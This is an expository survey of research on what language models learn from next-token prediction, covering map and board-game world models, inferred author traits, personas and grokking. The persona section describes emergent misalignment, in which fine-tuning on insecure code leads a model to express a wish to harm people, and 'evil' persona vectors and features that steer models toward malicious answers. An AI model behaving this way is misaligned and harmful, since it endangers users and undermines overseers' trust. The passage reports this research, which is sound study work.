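Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their program started with the real intersections and added a real street whenever a route used one. When a route took an impossible turn, the program added the false street that made as much of the remaining route valid as possible. It could not add streets longer than a set limit.

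The map from the network trained on random walks had streets that passed over other streets and some that ran in impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that went east. To check whether occasional random errors could have caused this, the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map built from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors did not look like random mistakes in following a correct map.

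They then tested the networks with detours. As a network generated a route, they sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one and let it continue. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

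Routes in the shortest-path training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such routes would include one. The success rate fell by almost a third, so one detour was usually enough to make this network fail.

The network trained on random walks handled detours much better, even though its recovered map looked impossible. When half of its turns could be replaced, it still completed 97 per cent of its routes. The map is evidence that the network's knowledge was inconsistent, but this had little effect on the task until detours were very frequent.

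These networks meet the weaker standard because they contain a readable record of their location, but the researchers did not edit that record to test whether the networks use it. Neither kind of training fully met the stricter standard. Training on shortest paths did not produce a complete map, and training on random walks produced a map that distinguishes places but does not reliably show when two routes lead to the same place.

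### The same tests on Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two Othello networks described earlier. Here, a detour meant that the researchers replaced the network's move with another legal one.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% detours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97 |

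The network trained on random games passed all of these tests. It therefore comes close to meeting the completeness requirement as well as the weaker standard, despite the evidence that it works by local rules. A full enough set of local rules can apparently produce consistent behaviour.

The championship network failed, although a probe could read over 90 per cent of the board's squares correctly from it. It had far fewer training games, which may explain part of the difference. Its task was also different, because strong players avoid many legal moves, and a good predictor of their play should give those moves very low probabilities. The researchers note that random data produced more complete models in both Othello and the taxi experiment. Random data cover a wider range of states and legal moves, so a network that ignored part of the rules would make more prediction errors during training.

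### From planetary orbits to forces

In the taxi and Othello tests, each network does the same task it was trained on. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could apply what it had learned to a new task. They based the test on the history of astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found geometric patterns that predicted the positions of the planets. Isaac Newton later explained these patterns with laws of motion and gravity that also applied to many other problems.

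The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They turned the positions of the sun and planets into tokens and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems not in the training data.

They then tested its inductive bias, which is the kind of pattern a learner tends to infer when its examples fit many different patterns. The inductive bias probe works as follows:

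1. The researchers invent a new task whose answers depend only on the true state. In Othello, for example, they assign each board a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of this task.
3. They record the copy's predictions for inputs that were not among those examples.
4. They repeat this for 100 invented tasks and compare the predictions for different inputs.

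If the network has learned to think in terms of boards, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label from each copy, whatever the task. Lists that lead to different boards should often get different labels. For tasks with a fixed number of states, the probe gives two scores:

respecting state = probability of the same prediction for two inputs in the same state

distinguishing state = probability of different predictions for two inputs in different states

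The researchers rescale both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The probe measures only whether the network generalises by state, so no particular answer has to be right for an unlabelled board.

For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the invented tasks used weighted sums of these quantities. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. An ideal learner given the true state would not have done this.

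### The law of gravity that the network failed to find

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives its size as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. A simple method that used the true state and the same amount of data did well.

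Next they fine-tuned the network on about 10,000 solar systems and ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance, and another made it proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the search used predictions from a learner with access to the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

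The odd formulas mainly show that the predictions followed no simple law. Symbolic regression will return some formula even for poor predictions, so the results do not mean that the network stores a cosine of a cosine. The variation in results between samples is better evidence than the odd form of any one formula.

This test could also be unfair. When a sun is much heavier than its planets, a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the mass is hard to infer from positions alone and barely helps a network predict them. But the force does depend on that mass. The researchers reduced this problem in several ways. For our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which removes the effect of constant masses. In the larger experiment, they gave the network two true force values from each test sequence. They also trained a network on pairs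 of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal more about both. The formula they recovered was still wrong, because it had the force falling exponentially with distance.

The orbit results therefore count strongly against transferability. They are less informative about the weaker standard, because fine-tuning can fail to use information present in the activations. The network may have learned something closer to Kepler's geometry, which would be enough for its original task.

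### What the inductive bias probe found in Othello

The same probe gave mixed results on simpler worlds. In one, a walker on a line of five positions could step left, step right or stay put. The table compares networks after next-token training with networks that started the invented tasks from random weights. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| World and network | Respecting state: untrained | Respecting state: pretrained | Distinguishing state: untrained | Distinguishing state: pretrained |
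|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Line, LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

In Othello, pretraining did not make the transformer better at respecting the board and made it worse at distinguishing boards. This is surprising because the network trained on random games did well in the taxi study. The two experiments used different networks, and the later one's top predictions were legal only about 90 per cent of the time, so weaker training may explain part of the difference. The later test also used openings with the same ten moves in different orders, which made the boards hard to tell apart. The tests also measure different things, since a network can use the board consistently to predict moves without using it to learn a new task.

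Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that the networks relied instead on which moves were legal next. When they fine-tuned a network to predict the board, the predicted board often had some squares wrong but exactly the right legal moves. On the invented tasks, networks also gave more similar predictions for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves. Rofin and colleagues' measurements offer an explanation, since direct learning rewards a network only for learning the parts of the board that affect the next move.

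Networks that scored higher on the probe were also better at learning three real properties of the board, such as whether black or white had more discs.

### Places, dates and programs in language models

Large language models learn from text about many subjects, so researchers can check only parts of what the models represent. Rofin and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that these models represent the situation behind the text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found representations of space and time, from which probes could read where places are and when events happened. Jin and Rinard (2024) trained language models on computer programs and found representations of the program's state at a given point as it runs.

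Both results are evidence that a state can be decoded. The result for programs is more striking because a program's state changes with each instruction, so it is unlikely to be recoverable from word counts, whereas a rough map of geography can be.

Other results come closer to showing transfer. Patel and Pavlick, cited by Vafa and colleagues, found that larger language models could match directions such as north and east to positions on a grid, across various layouts. The 2025 study cites evidence that language models can combine scattered facts from their training data and use the result in other tasks. A model could do either without a complete representation of the subject, and could still be inconsistent elsewhere.

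The 2024 study found inconsistencies of this kind with a seating puzzle for three people. When the clues fully determined the seating, GPT-4 always answered correctly. The researchers then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether further statements were consistent with each set. Its compression score was 0.21, and its distinction recall was 0.56. One disagreement in up to five questions counted as a failure, so the low compression score does not mean that most of its answers were wrong. Still, the results show that a model can solve every fully determined puzzle and be inconsistent on those with more than one possible arrangement. GPT-4 is now an old model, and these numbers are not estimates for current systems.

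### Training for global consistency

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested whether networks use a general rule to fill gaps in their training data. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions that lead from one to another. In one world, the action "right" always undoes "left". A network trained on an example where "left" leads from state 1 to state 2 could infer that "right" leads from 2 back to 1. The researchers kept 5 per cent of the transitions out of training, choosing only ones that could be inferred from the rest in this way.

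They compared two kinds of training on the same two-step paths. In next-state training, the network predicts each state after seeing the true state before it. In compositional training, the network sees the starting state and both actions but not the state in between, so it has to work out their combined effect. Small transformers with next-state training learned every transition in their data but did no better than chance on transitions missing from it. With compositional training, they predicted at least 93 per cent of the missing transitions correctly.

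Either network had enough capacity to memorise every transition instead of learning the rule. Listing the result of both actions in all 1,024 states takes about 20,000 bits, and a network with 330,000 weights could hold about 1.2 million bits at the 3.6 bits per weight measured earlier. With next-state training, the network can learn each transition as a separate fact, but compositional training requires it to use the result of one action as the starting point for another, which seems to encourage a shared representation. Next-state training still failed when the network and the world were made larger.

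Compositional training also worked for worlds where the order of two actions made no difference, or where one action equalled two others in succession, but it failed when repeating an action three, four or five times led back to the start. It also became less reliable when one missing transition depended on another. With two-step paths, accuracy was 95 per cent for transitions that followed directly from the data, 49 per cent for those that needed one more round of inference, and 15 per cent for those that needed two more. Training on four-step paths raised accuracy to 95 per cent for transitions that needed one more round.

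Detkov and Thomson found a similar pattern in pretrained language models with up to 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on the family relations of 512 renamed people. They trained some models on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others on sentences that omitted the middle person, such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". On grandparent relations missing from the training data, accuracy was about 1 per cent with the first wording and 73 per cent with the second.

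The second wording nearly states the answer, since a parent's parent is a grandparent. When the researchers removed the paths that gave such help in a control experiment, a small transformer's accuracy in an artificial world fell from 92 to 50 per cent. That is still far above chance, so the network had learned more than a change of wording. But the language models did not learn to infer a child from a parent with either wording. In artificial family trees, this inference worked 99 per cent of the time when every parent had one child, and 63 per cent when parents had a one-in-ten chance of a second.

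## Models of the writer: traits, beliefs and skill

The next word of a text depends on the writer as well as the situation described. A strong and a weak chess player choose different moves from the same position, and two people reviewing the same meal may use opposite adjectives. Pretraining text comes from many writers, usually without any description of them, so a network can predict better by inferring something about the writer from the words so far.

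### Predicting a mixture of authors

Suppose that each text has one author, whom the predictor cannot identify for certain. An ideal predictor gives the next word the probability

p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(author | text so far) × p(next word | text so far, author)

where the sum runs over all possible authors. The probabilities of the authors form a belief state, as in the weather diary, except that the hidden state never changes.

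As an invented example, a newspaper prints equal numbers of unsigned columns by an astronomer and an astrologer. One column begins "Mars is in Leo this month, so you will", an opening that both writers are equally likely to use. The astronomer's next word is "see" with probability 0.60 and "feel" with probability 0.05. For the astrologer, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.50.

1. The probability of "see" is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.35, and the probability of "feel" is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.275.
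2. The next word is "feel". The probability that the astrologer is writing rises to 0.25 / 0.275 = 0.91.
3. The column later reaches "Venus will bring". The astrologer's next word is "love" with probability 0.40, and the astronomer's with probability 0.01. If the words in between reveal nothing about the author, the probability of "love" is 0.91 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.36.

A predictor that still assigned both authors equal probability would give "love" a probability of 0.205. If the word is "love", inferring the author lowers the loss at that word from 2.29 bits to 1.46.

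A network could get the same benefit by learning directly that "feel" makes "love" more likely later. But an author has many habits, and each is evidence about all the others. Linking a hundred habits directly to one another takes 4,950 links, while a network that represents the author needs only a hundred, one between each habit and that representation. By the compression argument, representing the author becomes worthwhile once authors differ in enough ways.

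In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a recurrent network on an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each with ten statements and no named author. A third of the articles came from authors who believed one set of statements, a third from authors who believed another set, and a third from authors who believed everything in both, including contradictions. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent the second, and 36 per cent only the third.

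A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy. If each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large with no overlap, an ideal observer would score 97.9 per cent, because one in 16 authors of the third kind would draw all five statements from the same set by chance. The activations therefore contained nearly all the available information about the kind of author. The network also used this information, since it generated text like that of the first kind of author 89 per cent of the time when Andreas started it from the average activations for that kind.

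### Sentiment in product reviews

Product reviews resemble this encyclopedia because reviewers disagree with one another but each review usually expresses one opinion. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. Training made a single pass over the reviews and did not use their star ratings.

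The researchers then tested how well the network's activations separated positive from negative film reviews. A simple threshold on one unit was right 92.30 per cent of the time, and a classifier that used all 4,096 units was right 92.88 per cent, so that one unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. But an earlier classifier that used short sequences of words, and learned from labelled reviews, had scored 91.87 per cent. Sentiment is easy to read from the words themselves, so the unit's accuracy alone is weak evidence of how the network predicts.

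The intervention described earlier, in which the researchers fixed the unit's value, is stronger evidence. They used −1 for negative reviews, although Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say they used zero. Fixing the value did not fully control sentiment, since the negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

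"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" suggests that the network probably learned sentiment because a reviewer's opinion helps predict the rest of the review, but leaves open why the network represented it so precisely in one unit. The paper also calls it unrealistic to expect a network trained on novels to track a reviewer's exact opinion. This fits the account of mixed authors, in which a network benefits from representing only the differences between writers that affect its training text.

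### Skill in chess games

Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results, so researchers can check a network's estimate of a player's skill against a known value. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks learned to predict the next character in lists of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given the rules or the players' ratings.

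The larger network chose legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. It scored 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, against the chess program Stockfish 16 at its weakest setting, which is rated about 1300. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying stored games.

Karvonen trained linear probes to classify the contents of each square, with 13 possibilities including "empty". Other probes classified a player's rating as below 1550 or above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

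| Network | Square contents (%) | Player skill (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6 | 90.5 |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1 | 88.6 |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0 | 70.2 |

As in the Othello study, the untrained networks provide the baseline. Estimating exact ratings gave a less clear result. The average error was 150 points for the trained network and 215 for an untrained one, but most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor estimate was seldom far off.

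The board was easiest to read at layer 6 of the 8-layer network and layer 12 of the 16-layer network, while skill was easiest to read at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the position and the plausible moves while it estimates skill, then uses that estimate to choose among the moves.

He tested the board representation by deleting a piece that the network was about to move from its activations, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. With this edit, 92.0 per cent of the larger network's moves were legal on the changed board, compared with 40.5 per cent without it. The edit also made the network's representation of some other pawns less distinct. The network therefore meets the weaker standard for a world model, even though it learned from human games. Training on human games had given poor results in Othello, but with a much smaller dataset.

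To edit the network's estimate of skill, Karvonen averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The difference between the averages is a skill vector, which he added to the activations to raise the estimate or subtracted to lower it. The edited networks then played Stockfish, either from the normal starting position or after 20 random moves. Each figure comes from 5,000 games.

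| Network and start | No edit (% won) | Skill raised (% won) | Skill lowered (% won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The drop after lowering skill is weak evidence by itself. Over 98 per cent of the network's moves were still legal, but many kinds of damage would make it play worse. The improvement is much harder to explain as damage. Karvonen reports the best results from a range of edit settings, which makes the small gains from the normal position less certain. But over 5,000 games, chance changes a win rate by only about a percentage point, so picking the best setting can't explain a rise from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent.

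The edit may have helped so much because the random openings made the players look weak. Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of such games as the work of weak players. If the network's predictions relied on a similar estimate, it would have predicted weak moves for the rest of the game, and raising the estimate would have restored some of its performance. A network trained to predict can therefore perform below its ability when the text suggests an unskilled writer.

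### What characters believe and want

A character in a story can be wrong about the world, so a good predictor may need to represent the character's beliefs separately from the facts. In one of Andreas's examples, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 generated text in which Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt included the detail that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model generated text in which Pat expects the ball to land first, followed by an explanation of why this is wrong. This evidence is only suggestive, because it is a single case and OpenAI had trained this version further to follow instructions.

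Andreas also reviews an experiment he published with Li and Nye in 2021, which used laboratory instructions and text adventure games. Linear probes read the properties of objects from the model's activations with up to 97 per cent accuracy, even when the text only implied them. In the games, the probes could distinguish facts the text had not yet settled from facts it had ruled out. After the researchers edited a beaker's representation from full to empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out.

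Andreas interprets these representations as the beliefs of the person in the text. But in such texts the person's beliefs usually match the situation described, so a network with only a world model would give much the same results. Also, the models in this experiment, BART and T5, learned by restoring damaged text rather than purely by predicting the next token.

Context can also suggest what a writer wants. Lin, Hilton and Evans asked models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of the answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave information about the test questions, so they must have affected which answer the model gave out of those it could already produce.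 But the Professor Smith prompt stated that its author wanted to be truthful, so the experiment partly tests whether a model can follow a description rather than infer a goal.

### Personas before and after fine-tuning

Chatbots answer in a fairly stable character, which developers call the Assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that this character comes largely from pretraining. They propose that a network learns from pretraining text to simulate many personas, or characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots, and that later training selects and refines one of them. In the formula for mixed authors, later training would mainly change the probability of each author.

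Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the beginnings of such personas in OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published copies from different stages of pretraining. They gave each copy a description such as "Alex operates with intent to cause harm" and had it continue the text. They did the same with a harmless character, and used another model to discard continuations that were incoherent or out of character. Then

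persona vector = average activations for "evil" text − average activations for harmless text

which is the same method that Karvonen used for skill. Adding the vector to the activations made the model's later answers more malicious. This already worked after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and vectors from early copies still affected the finished chatbot. The method needs a model that can write coherent text, so the trait may have been present even earlier.

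The early vectors were still far from their final form, with a cosine similarity to the final vector of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Traits also developed at different rates. The "evil" vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had little effect even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe "evil" as a shallow trait that is common online, so its early appearance does not show that the network could already simulate a whole character.

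Fine-tuning on a narrow task can shift a model's persona in many other situations. In one case, called emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what kind of character would write such code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of possible characters are malicious, and that malicious characters write insecure code half the time while the others do so 1 per cent of the time. After one insecure answer, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the character is malicious from 1 to 34 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, and both kinds of character would comply equally often, the probability would stay at 1 per cent.

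The experiments match this prediction. When researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly requested insecure code, fine-tuning on the same code no longer produced broad misbehaviour. Marks and colleagues do not think fine-tuning literally applies Bayes' rule, and they consider the strictest form of that view too strong for the evidence.

Researchers have also found some of the representations involved. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, few of which are active at once. It was trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o before any fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly pushed the model towards misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the paper calls it the "toxic persona". In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona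 Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. By strengthening single features, they got well-behaved models to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal.

Vetter and colleagues traced the features to a sample of one million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination, but this does not prove that the features came from those stories. In a 2026 experiment cited by Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues changed the training text itself. The finished assistant behaved worse when they added more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text, and better when they added descriptions of well-behaved AI.

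The Assistant also seems to draw on a character that exists before fine-tuning. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the Assistant to a single direction in the activations. Marks and colleagues report that pretrained models have the same direction, where it appears to represent people with similar traits, such as helpful professionals. Some prompts and emotional conversations moved models away from the Assistant along this direction, and they then behaved less like it.

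### Agents, simulators and predictors

Andreas calls language models "models of agents" in a narrow sense. In his account, a writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention from them, and produces text to carry it out. The network is given only the text, but it can infer a partial representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intention, and use it to predict what comes next. For example, to complete "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a network has to model, at least roughly, what else someone with this belief would think. The network as a whole need not share the belief, and the encyclopedia network had no consistent beliefs across its articles.

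In the essay *Simulators* (2022), janus compares a language model to the laws of physics. Physical laws determine how a system changes from one moment to the next, and a language model gives probabilities for the next token in a text. Repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text runs a simulation, which may contain characters with goals. On this view, a character's goals belong to the simulation and not to the model, just as a person's goals do not belong to the laws of physics.

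Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, objects to calling these networks imitators or simulators. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what a person will write can take more intelligence than writing it. His examples include the following:

- A list gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Its author can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a predictor that first sees 8,633 has to find its factors. With large enough primes, this becomes impractical.
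- A scientific paper reports the result of an experiment. The authors only had to observe the result, while the predictor has to work it out from the description.
- A writer may spend an hour on a rap verse, but the network has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps.
- Someone makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Inventing them takes almost no thought, but giving "mongo" even a 20 per cent chance in advance would take extraordinary knowledge of the speaker.

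Yudkowsky also points out that a predictor has to anticipate people's mistakes. An actress who correctly guesses the errors of the person she plays is not necessarily as error-prone as that person. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if networks solved it by thinking as people do.

The researcher Jan Kulveit replied that the conclusion about intelligence is right but the comparison is confused. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and predicting every signal from the retina perfectly would be as hard as predicting every word on the internet. We can say which task is harder only for stated levels of performance. Kulveit thought the important differences lay in the data and in the structure and limits of brains and networks. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to rebut the claim that a network trained on human text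 cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it.

Other comments questioned how far the argument applies to real networks. One pointed out that nothing guarantees that a network of practical size will ever predict well enough to need such abilities. Another cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that a model's own output gradually takes it away from the human text it learned to predict, so good prediction doesn't guarantee good long answers. A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post accepted its claim about the training task but said that this claim did not support the title's claim about what the networks are. The distinction matters because gradient descent can miss a solution that would lower the loss, as it did in the path-finding task described earlier.

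### People and models at the same task

By 2022, even small language models were better than people at next-token prediction. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, asked 60 people to guess successive tokens of web text, showing them the right answer after each guess. The participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo with 125 million weights was more accurate than every participant. Seven people who made over 500 guesses each did no better than average. The gap between people and models was much smaller for tokens that were whole words, so people's unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of the gap.

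The loss depends on probabilities rather than best guesses, but nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore showed people two candidates, the true token and one that GPT-2 had generated, and asked how likely each was. Because all the probabilities add up to 1,

p(true token) = 1 / Σ [p(candidate) / p(true token)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The researchers estimated the sum from about ten candidates per passage. By this measure, people did worse than the smallest GPT-2. The estimate is rough, because participants could choose from only 11 answers, some found the scoring hard to understand, and the method heavily penalises misplaced confidence.

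People nevertheless wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor must give suitable probabilities to all the plausible ones, which often requires broad factual knowledge. This supports Yudkowsky's distinction between writing and predicting. It also shows that a network can have a lower average loss than people without matching their understanding.

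### Inferring traits, simulating reasoning and having aims

A network can infer a writer's traits without reproducing the writer's reasoning, and it could do both of these things without having aims of its own. The interventions on sentiment and chess skill are good evidence that networks infer some traits and use them.

The evidence that networks simulate a person's reasoning is much weaker. Karvonen's network plays at about the level of a weak club player, but the experiments do not show that it considers possible replies as such a player would. Andreas notes that planning programs usually search through branching possibilities for as long as they need, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token. A transformer can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, but it can still predict someone's conclusion correctly through a different process from the person's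 own, just as the actress can reproduce a person's mistakes without sharing the confusion that caused them.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the network itself has goals. At one extreme, it has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant, while at the other it is a neutral simulator and only its characters have goals. A finished chatbot sometimes behaves like a pure predictor. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it continued them as if they were part of a programming file.

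Another test, which gave a different result, used a user's message that promised a coin flip: heads would mean a probability problem about dice, and tails a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the outcome of the flip. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, even though it was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Versions with other tasks gave similar results. This could mean that the network itself has preferences, that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters, or that the network now predicts stories that go the way the Assistant would like. The pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave heads and tails about equal probability, so the bias towards heads came from later training rather than from next-token prediction.

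## Grokking: generalisation that arrives after memorisation

Most of the experiments on games, maps and writers examined networks after training, so they show what a network learned but not when. Researchers can more easily watch a network move from memorising answers to using a rule when it is trained on a small table of sums, because they can test it on every sum in the table. Such a network sometimes fits all its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begins to answer the held-out ones correctly, which researchers call grokking.

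### A thousandfold delay

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, the number after 96 is 0, so 96 + 2 = 1. Their best-known example was division, where x / y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For instance, 1 / 2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1.

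The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, since y cannot be zero. The researchers trained the network on a random half and held out the rest. Each number was a separate token with no digits, so the network could learn how the numbers were related only from the training equations.

The network had more than enough capacity to memorise the training half. It had about 400,000 weights, excluding token embeddings, so at the 3.6 bits per weight measured earlier it could store about 1.4 million bits, while the training answers take only about 31,000. Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

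The late drop is in held-out loss. Training loss was already near zero, so someone watching only training loss would have missed the change. Held-out loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, and then fell. During the rise, held-out accuracy stayed near chance, which means the network was becoming more confident in its wrong answers.

The delay depends on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the entries used for training, a 1 per cent cut in the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, training and held-out performance improved together. On some tables, the network never generalised within the training budget. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, this was true even with 95 per cent of the entries used for training.

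### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what rule such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every training step used all of these training pairs, so one step was one epoch. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs.

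The network adds by turning numbers into rotations. A 12-hour clock shows how this works, because each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. To add 7 and 8:

1. Turn each number into an angle, and represent the angle by its cosine and sine. The number 7 becomes A = 210°, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.50. The number 8 becomes B = 240°, with cosine −0.50 and sine −0.87.
2. Combine them using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The first gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, or 3 o'clock.
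3. Score each possible answer, with angle C, by cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. The answer 3 scores 1, the answers 2 and 4 score 0.87, and the answer 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

The two angles add up to 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, so the wrapping needs no separate step.

With 113 numbers, a single circle separates the answers poorly, because the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used five circles. Adding 1 moves 14 places around the first, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places around the others. Nanda and colleagues call these numbers the key frequencies. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first circle but scores badly on two of the others. If all five circles count equally, its total is 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

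The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the network's output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions in the network's activations that carry the sines and cosines for the five circles, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess among 113 answers. The network therefore relies almost entirely on this circuit.

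### The rule forms before the drop

Once they knew the final circuit, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They used two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while ordinary measures of performance stay flat.

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the rule becomes able to give the answers by itself.
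- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are missing from the output. It rises as the network comes to rely on the rule instead of stored answers.

These measures divide the training run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
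| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Near zero | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Near zero | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the first phase, the network stores the training answers and does not use the key frequencies. In the second, it gradually builds the rule, although training loss and held-out loss both stay flat for 8,000 epochs. The sudden drop comes in the third phase, when the network loses its stored answers. Until then, the stored answers probably interfere with the rule on unseen pairs, for which the network has no correct answers stored.

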